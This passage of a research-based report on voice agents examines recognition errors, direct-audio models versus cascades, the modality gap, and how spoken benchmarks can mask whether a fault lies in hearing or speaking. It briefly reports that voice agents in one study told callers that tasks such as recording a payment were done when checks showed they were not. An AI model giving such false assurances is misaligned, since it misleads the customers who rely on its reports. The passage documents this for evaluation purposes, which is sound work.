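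One score measured how well the agent achieved the customer's goal despite recognition errors. Human reviewers' scores were 12% to 27% as high as the models' scores on telecom calls, and 38% to 66% as high on retail calls. The reviewers disagreed more on this measure than on any other, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three reviewers gave low scores on telecom calls. The models' scores agreed much better with the human scores on simpler matters, such as whether a conversation took more turns than necessary.

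Callers don't reliably report the errors either. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), simulated callers said they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) failed a check of what the agent had done. The agents had given assurances such as "your payment is recorded". Real customers might be more suspicious than simulated ones.

Callers who give up leave little evidence. If someone hangs up after spelling their name for the third time, the record may show only a short call without an order. A company that counts a call as a success whenever no employee had to take it would count this one. Susskind's pizzeria learned about its bug from a customer who was willing to make the trip, and others may have ordered somewhere else.

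Some people also change how they speak. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study by Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, in which African American users said they adjusted their speech so that recognisers would understand them. Recognisers will make fewer errors on recordings of this adjusted speech than they would have made on the users' ordinary speech, and a company that measures its error rate from those recordings won't see the extra effort.

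## Do models that take in audio directly avoid recognition errors?

Speech-language models still mishear, but the best recent tests suggest that they handle loud noise somewhat better than cascades do. They capture the general meaning of a request more reliably than its details.

There are two main arguments for giving a language model the audio itself. The first is that the model can interpret an unclear "fifteen" using both the sound and the rest of the request, instead of receiving only the recogniser's choice. The second is that audio carries tone and emphasis. A caller may say "yes" so doubtfully that a human clerk would check before placing the order, but the transcript contains only the word "yes".

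### How much information does a transcript lose?

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines a quantity for what the audio could add. Let A be the audio, T the recogniser's transcript and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. The *acoustic surplus* is the information about the answer that the audio contains and the transcript lacks:

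acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Suppose callers are equally likely to say "fifteen" and "fifty", and the audio is clear enough to tell them apart. The audio supplies one bit of information about which number the caller said. If the recogniser confuses the two numbers one time in ten, the transcript supplies about 0.53 bits, or 0.47 fewer than the audio. With a perfect recogniser, the transcript would also supply one bit.

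The surplus also depends on the task. It is close to zero for identifying the topic of a news story, since a word like "football" reveals the topic, but probably larger for detecting sarcasm. When the surplus is large, a model could benefit from the audio, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

### Comparing a model with its own cascade

Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is near zero, a speech-language model should behave just like a cascade, with the same right answers and the same mistakes. A fair test needs the same language model in both systems, since otherwise any difference might come from better reasoning rather than from access to the audio.

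Billa therefore paired three open speech-language models with matched cascades, in which the Whisper recogniser passes its transcript to the same text model the speech-language model was built on. A fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no matched cascade because its language model isn't public. Synthetic voices read out news stories, film-review sentences and commonsense questions. For emotion and sarcasm, Billa used recorded dialogue from television shows.

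Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often two systems give the same answer, after allowing for chance. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Ultravox, an open model built on Llama 3.1, agreed closely with its matched cascade on news topics (κ = 0.93). If the four topics were equally common, the two would have given the same answer about 95% of the time. On commonsense questions, κ was 0.78 with the matched cascade but 0.65 with a cascade that used a different language model, so an unmatched comparison would have exaggerated the effect of taking in audio directly.

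Two accurate systems often agree because both are right, so their shared mistakes are more revealing. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct. For example, both systems filed a story about iTunes under business instead of science and technology. Other shared errors began with a misheard word. In one commonsense question, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York instead of Toronto.

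Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its cascade, with a κ of 0.54 on the sentiment of film reviews and 0.05 on sarcasm. But it was right about sarcasm only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its different way of processing the audio was no better.

These results are limited evidence about mishearing, because the speech was clean and synthetic, and a good recogniser makes few errors on such speech. Billa also added a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker. With this noise, Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell by 10.2 percentage points, from 90.4% to 80.2%, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the cascade to almost 6 behind. This is a reason not to choose a system by its score on clean audio, but the two systems use different language models, and Billa rightly asks elsewhere for comparisons that match them.

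### Is there a hidden transcript inside the model?

Billa then used the *logit lens* to look for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. A language model normally converts its internal state into words only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion to earlier layers too, showing which words the state most resembles at each one. In Ultravox, almost no words from the recording appeared in the first half of the network, but by the last layer examined, 34% of the decoded pieces of text matched the reference transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". This keeps the general sense but gets the date wrong, and a booking would depend on the date. The model may still hold the date in a form that the lens can't decode.

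Billa gave the decoded text to a separate copy of Llama to see whether the text alone was enough to answer the questions. The copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly on news topics (κ = 0.94), but much less on sentiment (κ = 0.14) and commonsense questions (κ = 0.25), so Ultravox must use more than the text recovered by the lens.

The other test, *concept erasure*, removes the parts of the internal state from which a simple linear model can predict the text. Accuracy then fell to almost zero on every task in both models. Removing a random part of the same size lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 83% to 79%. Billa concludes that both models depend on an internal text representation.

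This conclusion seems too strong. A model that had lost only the words of a film review could still guess its sentiment half the time, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Billa applied the erasure both while the model processed the audio and while it wrote its answer, so the erasure may have damaged its ability to write. After a different erasure, aimed at the sequence of characters, Ultravox scored 64% on sentiment but Qwen2-Audio scored zero. The logit lens results are better evidence that text-like representations form inside these models, though not that they amount to a full transcript.

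### Newer models in noise

The models in Billa's study are old by late 2026. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares a newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 on tasks closer to a voice agent's job. After training on the same written examples, both systems had to identify a user's intent, extract details such as a date or a music genre, and write function calls for a smart home. The table shows scores out of 100 for the larger, 7-billion-parameter versions.

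| Input | Intent: direct audio | Intent: cascade | Details: direct audio | Details: cascade | Function calls: direct audio | Function calls: cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | 92 | 91 | 83 | 84 | 94 | 94 |
| Clean speech | 86 | 82 | 65 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Moderate babble (5 dB) | 59 | 51 | 42 | 40 | 77 | 74 |
| Babble as loud as the user (0 dB) | 33 | 26 | 22 | 21 | 55 | 45 |

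In the first row, where both systems get accurate text, they do almost equally well, so the differences in the other rows probably come from how they handle sound. In the loudest noise, the direct audio model scored 10 points higher on function calls. In one example, the user said "Turn off the screen brightness", Whisper transcribed it as "turn off this room privately", and the cascade changed a privacy setting. Qwen2.5-Omni set the brightness to zero, as requested.

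Scores fell much more on details than on intent. Even with clean speech, the direct model's score dropped 18 points on details and only 6 on intent, though some of the errors in details may be spelling differences. In the smaller versions of the two systems, direct audio had no advantage on details once the noise was moderate. In one recording, the user asked for rap music and Whisper transcribed the request correctly, but Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock. An agent that made the same kind of mistake with a street number would correctly identify a delivery request but send the delivery to the wrong house.

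Choi and colleagues used the same recogniser and the same collection of background voices as Billa, yet found the opposite in heavy noise. Their newer speech-language model and different tasks may each explain part of the difference. At the same noise level, Billa's cascade lost less than 3 points on sentiment, while Choi and colleagues' cascade lost 45 points on function calls. A film review can still sound positive with several words missing, but a five-word command can't lose many and still be understood. The newer result is therefore more relevant to voice agents, although it covers one family of models and a single training run.

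Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, also found an advantage for direct audio, on 1,500 spoken questions about written passages. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 76% correctly with clean speech, against 72% for the cascade, and 56% in the heaviest noise, against 46%. Recognition errors don't explain the whole gap, because the cascade's language model scored only 73% even when it received the questions in writing. Qwen2.5-Omni seems to be better at the task itself. If that explains its lead of about 4 points on clean speech, roughly 6 of the 10 points in heavy noise come from using the audio directly. Warning the cascade's language model that the transcript might contain errors didn't help.

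A cascade with a good enough recogniser can still outperform a direct model. In *From Sound to Sense* (2026), systems had to find objects in aerial and satellite images from spoken descriptions. The best direct model succeeded 72% of the time. A cascade scored 53% with a weak recogniser and 81% with a strong one trained for the task, which was as good as working from accurate text. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with audio and with a recogniser's transcript, while GPT-4o-mini-audio did worse with audio than with a transcript.

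In EVA-Bench, performance dropped far less for the three commercial speech-to-speech models than for the cascades when callers had an accent or a noisy line. That fits the results of Choi and colleagues, but outside researchers can't build matched cascades for those commercial models. The speech-to-speech models may have better encoders, or language models that are better at recovering from a misheard name.

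### Does tone of voice affect the answer?

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether four open speech-language models lose tone of voice or retain it but fail to act on it. In their recordings, the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or in different emotional tones. For each model and pair of tones, they tried to read the tone from the model's internal state, then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when a written note stated the tone.

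In eight of the 11 combinations, the later layers contained the right tone, but in seven of those eight the model relied on it less than on the written note. The exception to this pattern of retaining tone but underusing it was Phi-4-Multimodal, which mostly lost emotional tone before the signal reached its language model. Peng and Nuchged also edited the internal states, for example by adding the typical difference between a question and a statement, and the answers shifted as expected. But the edit pushed the model towards one answer whether or not it was correct, so it shows that the signal can influence the answer, not that amplifying it would improve accuracy.

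Some commercial models have the same weakness. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that models recognised pain almost perfectly when speakers mentioned it, but not when only their voices conveyed it. OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of clips of neutral sentences from people who were not in pain. When it had to choose between two clips, it picked the second one all 208 times.

Other researchers have tested models on speech in which the words and the voice conflict. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), models mostly followed the words, even when told to trust the voice. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, found that some speech-to-speech agents respond mainly to what a transcript would contain. Their benchmark includes cases where a caller says "yes" to confirm an action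 but sounds reluctant or confused. They work for Hume AI, a voice AI company with a commercial interest in emotional speech, but their finding agrees with the academic work.

Models that take in audio directly probably do use tone when a question makes it relevant. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on questions whose answers can depend on stress, intonation or pauses. The model answered 80% correctly from the audio and 49% from text alone. A later paper, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), attributes part of this difference to how the model formatted its answers. On a call, the agent has to notice tone without being asked about it, such as when a caller sounds doubtful while confirming an order.

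### Why do spoken questions get worse answers?

Many speech-language models answer spoken questions less accurately than the same questions in writing, even when they seem to have recognised the words. Researchers call this difference the *modality gap*. Because of it, a voice agent may recognise a request correctly and still reason about it less well than a text agent would. Three explanations have some experimental support.

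Models that take in audio directly can still answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight speech-language models from four text models. On average, the new models scored 25 points lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on written ones. The new models also scored about 9 points lower than the originals on written questions, so the speech training had weakened them generally. The remaining 16 or so points were lost only when the questions were spoken.

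Xiang and colleagues suspected that the internal representation of a spoken word was too unlike that of the written word. Both are long lists of numbers, or vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction. For each piece of text, the researchers found the most similar slice of speech, then averaged these similarities over all pieces of text and all layers:

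alignment path score = average of [ highest cosine(speech slice, piece of text) ]

This score accounted for 81% of the variation in the modality gap among models trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters, but the relationship was weak among models whose parameters had all been retrained.

To test whether poor alignment lowers accuracy, the researchers took the three worst-aligned slices of speech in each question and turned their vectors to point in the same direction as those of the matching text. Accuracy rose in three of the four models and fell by almost 4 points in the fourth. In the best case, it rose from 33.5% to 38.5%, compared with 43.6% for written questions. Matching the vectors' length instead of their direction usually lowered accuracy.

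The vectors used for this repair came from the correct text, so the result is hard to interpret. In one example, a model misheard "Brittany" as "Britain" and answered correctly after the edit. The edit may have fixed a poorly aligned word, or it may have simply supplied the word the model had missed.

**Answers that go wrong in the last layers.** Hsu and colleagues found in *Geometric Alignment* that speech and text can become similar inside a model without leading to the same answer. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 reasoning questions in both spoken and written form. Its representations of the two were similar in the middle layers. When only one version led to the right answer, that version showed a stronger preference for the correct answer over its closest rival in the last six of the model's 28 layers. This shows where the two versions diverge, although a difference in preference is largely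 what one would expect when the answers differ.

Just before answering, the model also spread its attention more thinly over speech than over text. In the last layers, 90% of its attention covered a median of 3.7 times as many pieces of input for speech as for text. The researchers edited the model to concentrate its attention on fewer parts of the speech, without changing the input. The model then favoured one of the two possible answers more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. The edit therefore shows that the spread of attention affects how strongly the model favours an answer, but not that spreading it thinly causes wrong answers.

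Simple changes to the recording corrected some of the model's answers to the 178 questions it got right in writing but wrong in speech. Playing the audio 1.2 times as fast corrected 61, and cutting out silences corrected 68. A recogniser had transcribed 50 of the 61 questions correctly, which suggests that faster playback did not help mainly by making the words clearer. But it raised overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, or 22 questions in 1,000, so it must also have turned at least 39 right answers wrong.

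The explanation doesn't fit every model. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations of speech and text were never very similar, even in the middle layers, so poor alignment between the two is a more likely cause of its errors.

**Models can lose track of who said what in speech.** *Entity Binding* (Hsu and colleagues) splits the same kind of reasoning test into its four types of question. Most of the gap between text and speech came from one type, called "web of lies". In a typical puzzle, Alexis is truthful, Shenna says Alexis is truthful, Yolanda says Shenna is truthful, and so on, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 87% of these puzzles in text and 53% in speech, which is hardly better than guessing. Phi-4-Multimodal fell from 92% to 51%. On the other three types combined, Qwen2.5-Omni did slightly better with speech than with text.

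The researchers call this an *entity binding* failure: the model doesn't keep track of which statement belongs to which person. A voice agent faces a similar problem when a caller wants one parcel sent to her office and another to her sister. Hsu and colleagues tried to fix the failure by telling the models to list the people, write down each claim and then reason step by step.

| Spoken puzzles solved | Usual instructions | List people and claims first | Written puzzles, usual instructions |
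|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53% | 69% | 87% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 51% | 75% | 92% |

Giving the models more room to answer without the new instructions made no difference. The remedy could work even when the model got names wrong. In one puzzle, it wrote "Cass" for Ka and "Ignatia" for Inga but still reached the right answer. Replacing every name in the written puzzles with a random string lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points, so Hsu and colleagues argue that misheard names are not the cause.

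That does not rule out errors from hearing the same name inconsistently. A written puzzle stays solvable only if each person keeps the same random string throughout. A model listening to speech might hear a name as "Shenna" in one sentence and "Shanna" in the next, and so lose the link between them. Writing out a list would then help by settling on one spelling. Phi-4-Multimodal also reasoned step by step about written puzzles but almost always gave only an answer to spoken ones, so part of its improvement may come from being made to reason at all.

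### Attempts to close the gap

In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the gap by restoring the transcript. Their model, TextPro-SLM, uses a modified version of Whisper to produce ordinary text and a vector describing how the person spoke. The language model receives the vector first, then the text, which it processes as it would any written question.

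On six sets of questions, TextPro-SLM scored an average of 0.7 points lower with speech than its original text model did with text. The gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.3 for a plain cascade of Whisper and TextPro-SLM's original text model. The gap was larger on mathematics, at 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. TextPro-SLM was also better than the other models tested at identifying a speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent, averaging 65% against 59% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

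These results suggest that much of the gap arises because the language model receives speech in an unfamiliar form. Training accounts for some of the improvement, since the modified recogniser with an untrained language model had a gap of 3.6 points. But TextPro-SLM still depends on its transcript, as a cascade does. If the transcript contains a wrong number, a vector that summarises tone is unlikely to correct it.

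Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, kept the audio input and changed the training. They measure success by the *modality recovery rate*:

modality recovery rate = (accuracy on spoken questions / original text model's accuracy on written questions) × 100%

Their method, TARS, is a form of the reinforcement learning that Fan and colleagues used in SpeechGym. It rewards the model for correct answers, and also for internal states and written reasoning on a spoken question that resemble those from a successful attempt at the written version. With TARS, a version of Phi-4-Multimodal improved from 63% to 80% on spoken questions, and its recovery rate rose from 80% to just over 100%. Its word error rate in transcribing audiobooks hardly changed, at about 4.2%. The model became much better at answering spoken questions without becoming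 better at recognising words, at least in clear recordings.

Even with a recovery rate of 100%, the trained model was still 4 points worse with speech than with text, because it had also improved on written questions, to 84%. The formula doesn't capture this gap because it compares the new model with the original one. Training on written questions alone raised the recovery rate to 97%, so most of the improvement came from the model getting better at answering questions in general. *Geometric Alignment*, by Hsu and colleagues, suggests that speech-language models may also reason less well about speech because their spoken training data contains less reasoning.

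### Which results would separate the explanations?

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors, and so does plain mishearing.

| Explanation | Where the gap should be largest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | Noise, unusual names, similar numbers | A better encoder, or an accurate transcript |
| Poor alignment with text | Questions whose key words are least like their written form | Bringing speech vectors closer to text, even for words already recognised |
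| Late answer formation | Questions where speech and text look alike in the middle layers | Changes to the last layers, with the input left alone |
| Entity binding | Requests with several people or items, even if each is easy to hear | Writing down who or what each detail belongs to |

The existing experiments don't separate these explanations well, because most of the interventions could work for more than one reason. It would help to repeat Xiang and colleagues' edit only on words that the model can already transcribe correctly. If accuracy still rose, the edit would have to be doing more than supplying a missing word. For late answer formation, accuracy still needs to be measured. Hsu and colleagues showed that concentrating attention makes the model more decisive, and the explanation would be much stronger if the same edit also made the model correct more often.

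Testing entity binding requires puzzles that vary the number of people while keeping the number of reasoning steps the same. If the puzzles used names that are hard to confuse, such as Tom and Elizabeth, and the gap still grew with the number of people, binding would be a better explanation than inconsistent hearing. If the gap disappeared, the models had probably been mishearing the names.

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer answering single questions in synthetic speech. Commercial voice agents are newer, and many can reason before they reply, which resembles the remedy that worked for the puzzles, writing out a list of names and claims. But that remedy roughly tripled the amount of text the models generated, and a caller would have to wait for it.

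## Why can a benchmark score hide whether the fault is in hearing or speaking?

Most experiments on the modality gap grade written answers, but callers hear spoken ones. A test with spoken questions and answers is closer to a real call, but it has more steps that can go wrong. A score of 60% on such a test doesn't show whether the model misheard the questions, reasoned badly or spoke its answers unclearly, and some of the errors may not be the model's.

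### From a written puzzle to a percentage

Big Bench Audio is the set of 1,000 spoken puzzles on which Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 97%. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes how each puzzle contributes to a score:

1. The testers take a written puzzle, such as a chain of people who each say whether the previous one lies.
2. One of 23 synthetic voices reads it out.
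3. The model listens and answers aloud.
4. OpenAI's Whisper recogniser transcribes the answer.
5. A language model acting as judge compares the transcript with the official answer and marks it correct or incorrect.

The tested model is responsible only for step 3. The other steps can add errors to its score or hide errors it made.

| Step | How it can add an error | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
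| Synthetic voice | Misreads a name or symbol, so the model answers a different question | Speaks more clearly than real callers do |
| Recogniser | Writes "fifty" when the model clearly said "fifteen" | Writes "fifteen" when the model slurred the number |
| Judge | Rejects a correct answer in unusual wording | Accepts a wrong name as a spelling mistake |

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes turning existing text tests into spoken ones in the same way. It warns that a mistake may come from the model or from the synthetic voice that read the question. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI avoided or rewrote them. Artificial Analysis checked its recordings by transcribing them and comparing the result with the script, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand.

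A recogniser can also correct errors in the speech it transcribes. *GSLM2* (2026) reports that Whisper changed the wording of some deliberately ungrammatical sentences when transcribing them, which removed the contrast that the test depended on. Whisper could also transcribe the same four opening sentences differently in two versions of a story. These were test recordings rather than an agent's replies, but the same behaviour could hide an agent's speaking errors. If an agent garbles "fifteen Oak Street", a recogniser that favours familiar wording may still write the correct address, even though a caller would have had to ask the agent to repeat it.

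Silence can cause the opposite problem. If an agent says nothing and Whisper transcribes a sentence that was never spoken, as it often did in Zolkepli's tests, the judge will probably mark that sentence as a wrong answer. Engineers may then look for a reasoning fault when the agent never replied.

Big Bench Audio instructs its judge to accept misspelled names, such as "Lida" for "Leda". This makes sense for these puzzles, because Whisper cannot determine how a name is spelled and the answer is usually a number or a yes or no. In a test of customer-service calls, the same rule could pass an agent that had said the wrong customer's name. The judge must also grade the first answer if a reply contradicts itself, so a model that says "yes" and then corrects itself to "no" gets no credit for the correction.

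Model judges are fairly reliable when there is one clear answer. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 1,000 answers. The marks matched on 97.8% of answers overall and on every maths answer, but on only 84.3% of answers to graduate-level science questions, which needed more interpretation.

### Four versions of the same test

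Testers can give a model the same questions in four ways, with the question written or spoken and the answer written or spoken, to find out whether listening or speaking lowers its score more. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Written answer | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 80% | 76% |
| Spoken question | 70% | 60% |

Switching only the question to speech costs 10 percentage points, which is the *input loss*. Switching only the answer costs 4 points, the *output loss*. Switching both costs 20 points, which is 6 more than the two separate losses combined:

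interaction = (80 − 60) − (80 − 70) − (80 − 76) = 6

An interaction like this could arise if the model can work around an unclear question when it has room to write out its reasoning, but not when it has to start speaking. Speaking the answer lowers the score by 4 points when the question is written and by 10 when it is spoken, so anyone reporting output loss should specify which kind of question was used.

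If the developer publishes only the 60%, all of this is lost. Two other invented systems could have the same final score:

| System | Both written | Only question spoken | Only answer spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above) | 80% | 70% | 76% | 60% |
| B | 62% | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 78% | 64% | 60% |

System A's developers should probably work first on its hearing, and system C's developers on its spoken answers. System B handles speech well but needs a better language model. A company that can show replies on a screen should prefer system C, which gets 78% of spoken questions right when it answers in writing.

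Some published scores combine several tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that gave equal weight to Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and a test of conversational timing. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2%, followed by a Grok model with 75.7%. The 1.5-point difference could come from any of the three tests. The index has since dropped the timing test and added two measures from live conversations with people, so an overall score can also change because the formula has changed.

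### All four scores for real models

Researchers seldom publish all four scores, but Xiaomi did in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), its report on an open speech-to-speech model. Xiaomi used a synthesiser to read out 8,549 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and gave four models the same questions in each form. The last three columns show the calculation above applied to its results.

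| Model | Both written | Only question spoken | Only answer spoken | Both spoken | Input loss | Output loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 72.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 69.1% | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 74.1% | 67.8% | 63.4% | 51.8% | 6.3 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.7% | 67.9% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 2.8 | 70.7 | −14.6 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 71.1% | 29.9% | 16.7% | 31.9% | 41.2 | 54.4 | −56.4 |

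The four models scored within 4 points of one another in writing, but their scores ranged from 12% to 69% when both input and output were spoken. Step-Audio 2 mini lost more points by speaking than by listening, and it had an interaction similar to the one in the invented example.

The calculation makes little sense for Kimi-Audio and Baichuan-Audio. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Kimi-Audio's score of zero means it hardly ever gave a usable answer, not that it spoke correct answers unclearly. The interactions are negative because a model that has already lost nearly all its points has few left to lose.

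These were also base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. Each had to learn the format from five examples, and a model whose training included few spoken examples might fail for that reason alone. The released version of Kimi-Audio did much better on Big Bench Audio, answering 59% of spoken questions correctly in writing and 51% aloud. MiMo-Audio's advantage also deserves some caution, since Xiaomi designed both the model and the test.

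### Wrong words or unclear speech?

An output loss can still have two causes. The model may choose a worse answer when it has to speak, or it may choose a good answer and say it badly. *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an output loss for Qwen3-Omni but does not separate the two causes. Qwen3-Omni answered 83.7% of Big Bench Audio questions correctly in writing and 72.0% aloud. On a set of trivia questions, the drop was smaller, from 61.4% to 57.5%.

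Like Moshi, Step-Audio 2 mini writes text as it speaks, so researchers can check the words before they become sound. It alternates between small pieces of text and audio. Because each piece of audio becomes part of the input for the next piece of text, speaking can interfere with the wording of the answer.

In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured this on two sets of spoken maths questions. They scored the model's written replies, the text it produced while speaking, and a Whisper transcript of the speech. They also trained the model to choose the same words when speaking as when only writing.

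| Test | Written reply | Text produced while speaking | Transcript of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken-MQA, before training | 75.3% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
| Spoken-MQA, after training | 75.2% | 58.9% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K, before training | 69.2% | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K, after training | 69.9% | 56.9% | 35.3% |

Before training, the model's text answers on Spoken-MQA scored 43 points lower when it had to speak as well as write. The transcripts of its speech scored only another 4 points lower. The spoken questions were the same throughout, so mishearing doesn't explain the drop.

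Part of the loss may come from a limit on reply length. Step-Audio 2 mini could produce at most 4,096 tokens of text and audio combined, and speech uses many more tokens than text, so the model may have reached the limit before finishing long solutions. Tan and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Baichuan-Audio's limit counted only text, and the corresponding loss was much smaller, at 10 to 12 points. Telling Step-Audio 2 mini to reason step by step also widened its gap from 8 to 19 points on a set of human-recorded questions. This is consistent with longer answers being cut off, but longer answers also give the audio more chances to interfere with the text.

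After training, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 17 points for the text answers but fell by about 1 point for the spoken answers. A benchmark that scored only the text would show a large improvement that callers would not hear. In one variant of the training, the text was correct for 60.7% of Spoken-MQA questions and the speech for only 11.2%. Whisper's transcription errors probably explain little of such gaps, because the gap measured with Whisper was only 4 points before training.

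Output loss also varies with the task. In Xiaomi's tests, Step-Audio 2 mini lost 3 points on Big Bench Audio and 47 on Spoken-MQA when it answered aloud instead of in writing.

### Benchmarks that never listen to the reply

VoiceBench, which Chen, Yue and colleagues released in 2024, gives voice assistants spoken requests and grades the text of their replies. This is a reasonable way to compare how well models understand speech, and it keeps errors in transcribing the spoken replies out of the score. But an assistant could get full marks even if its speech were unintelligible.

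Despite its name, *S2SBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't test speech-to-speech in full. It gave models stories with two possible endings and checked which ending got the higher probability, so the models never had to compose an answer. Baichuan-Audio gave the right ending the higher probability for 79.6% of English stories in audio form. Qwen2.5, the text model it was built on, did so for 83.0% in written form.

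Fang and colleagues leave spoken answers to future work. They argue that Baichuan-Audio's results with written answers still reasonably reflect its overall understanding and reasoning, because its normal output mixes text and audio. Tan and colleagues later found evidence against this. When the released version of Baichuan-Audio had to speak its answers, its accuracy on Spoken-MQA fell from 66% to 54%, judged by its text alone.

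OpenAI scored the text of GPT-4o's replies, except in tests of the sound itself, such as voice cloning. Text is usually enough to tell whether a model gave dangerous instructions. But during testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. The transcript of such a reply could look normal, so OpenAI used a separate program to check the audio.

Transcripts can miss ordinary changes in speech quality too. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, trained small models to continue a recording, some with an internal stream of text and some without. Transcripts of the continuations scored much higher for coherence when the models had the text stream, but the voice resembled the original speaker less and its predicted sound quality was lower.

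A benchmark can simulate a whole phone call without testing the agent's speech. In the first version of τ-Voice that Artificial Analysis runs, the simulated caller reads the agent's own transcript instead of listening to its speech. If the agent leaves a letter out of a flight number when speaking, the caller still receives the correct number. EVA-Bench would catch that mistake because it checks the agent's audio.

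### Comparisons that change two things at once

A drop between two published scores can look like the result of speaking the answer when something else has changed too. *MiMo-Audio* includes a spoken version of MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model takes account of earlier parts of a conversation. Kimi-Audio scored 7.07% when it answered in writing and 1.01% when it answered aloud. It looks as though the model lost six sevenths of its correct answers by speaking.

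But Xiaomi also gave the model the earlier turns in different forms, as text when it tested written answers and as audio when it tested spoken ones. Kimi-Audio may have lost track of what people had said earlier, spoken its answers badly, or both. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the form of the history can matter a good deal. They attribute the strong results of a much larger model, Step-Audio-Chat, partly to the way it turns earlier speech into text.

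The scores are also very low. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 198 conversations, which would mean Kimi-Audio got 14 right in one condition and two in the other. A third run, with written history and spoken answers, would show how much of the difference came from speaking.

Changing the model between tests causes a similar problem. In 2024, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-4o's accuracy was 92% with written questions and answers, 74% with written questions and spoken answers, and 66% with spoken questions and answers. It concluded that spoken input and spoken output both lowered accuracy. But the 92% came from the August text model and the 66% from an October model built for live conversation, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

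The same experiment included a useful control, a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser, which did almost as well as GPT-4o in text. The cascade's questions and answers went through the same synthetic voices, recogniser and judge as those of the other systems, so those steps probably caused little of the 26-point gap. Including such a cascade is an easy way to check the scoring chain.

Lin, Hu and colleagues deliberately compared different models. GPT-5 solved 74.8% of competition maths problems in writing, while OpenAI's GPT-realtime solved 6.1% by voice. They did not use GPT-realtime with written questions as the baseline because it is built for speed whether questions are written or spoken. Their comparison makes sense for measuring how far voice products lag behind the best text models, but they acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of speech. Some of the gap may come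 from differences between the models, as with the comparison between GPT-5 and voice agents on τ-Voice.

A fair comparison of how a model handles written and spoken questions needs the same instructions for both, as well as the same model and questions. In *Geometric Alignment*, Hsu and colleagues re-examined four questions that Qwen2.5-Omni had seemed to get right when written and wrong when spoken. For one question, playing the recording faster changed the answer from wrong to right. When the researchers gave the written and spoken versions the same instructions, the model answered both correctly at the original speed.

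### Testing one ability at a time

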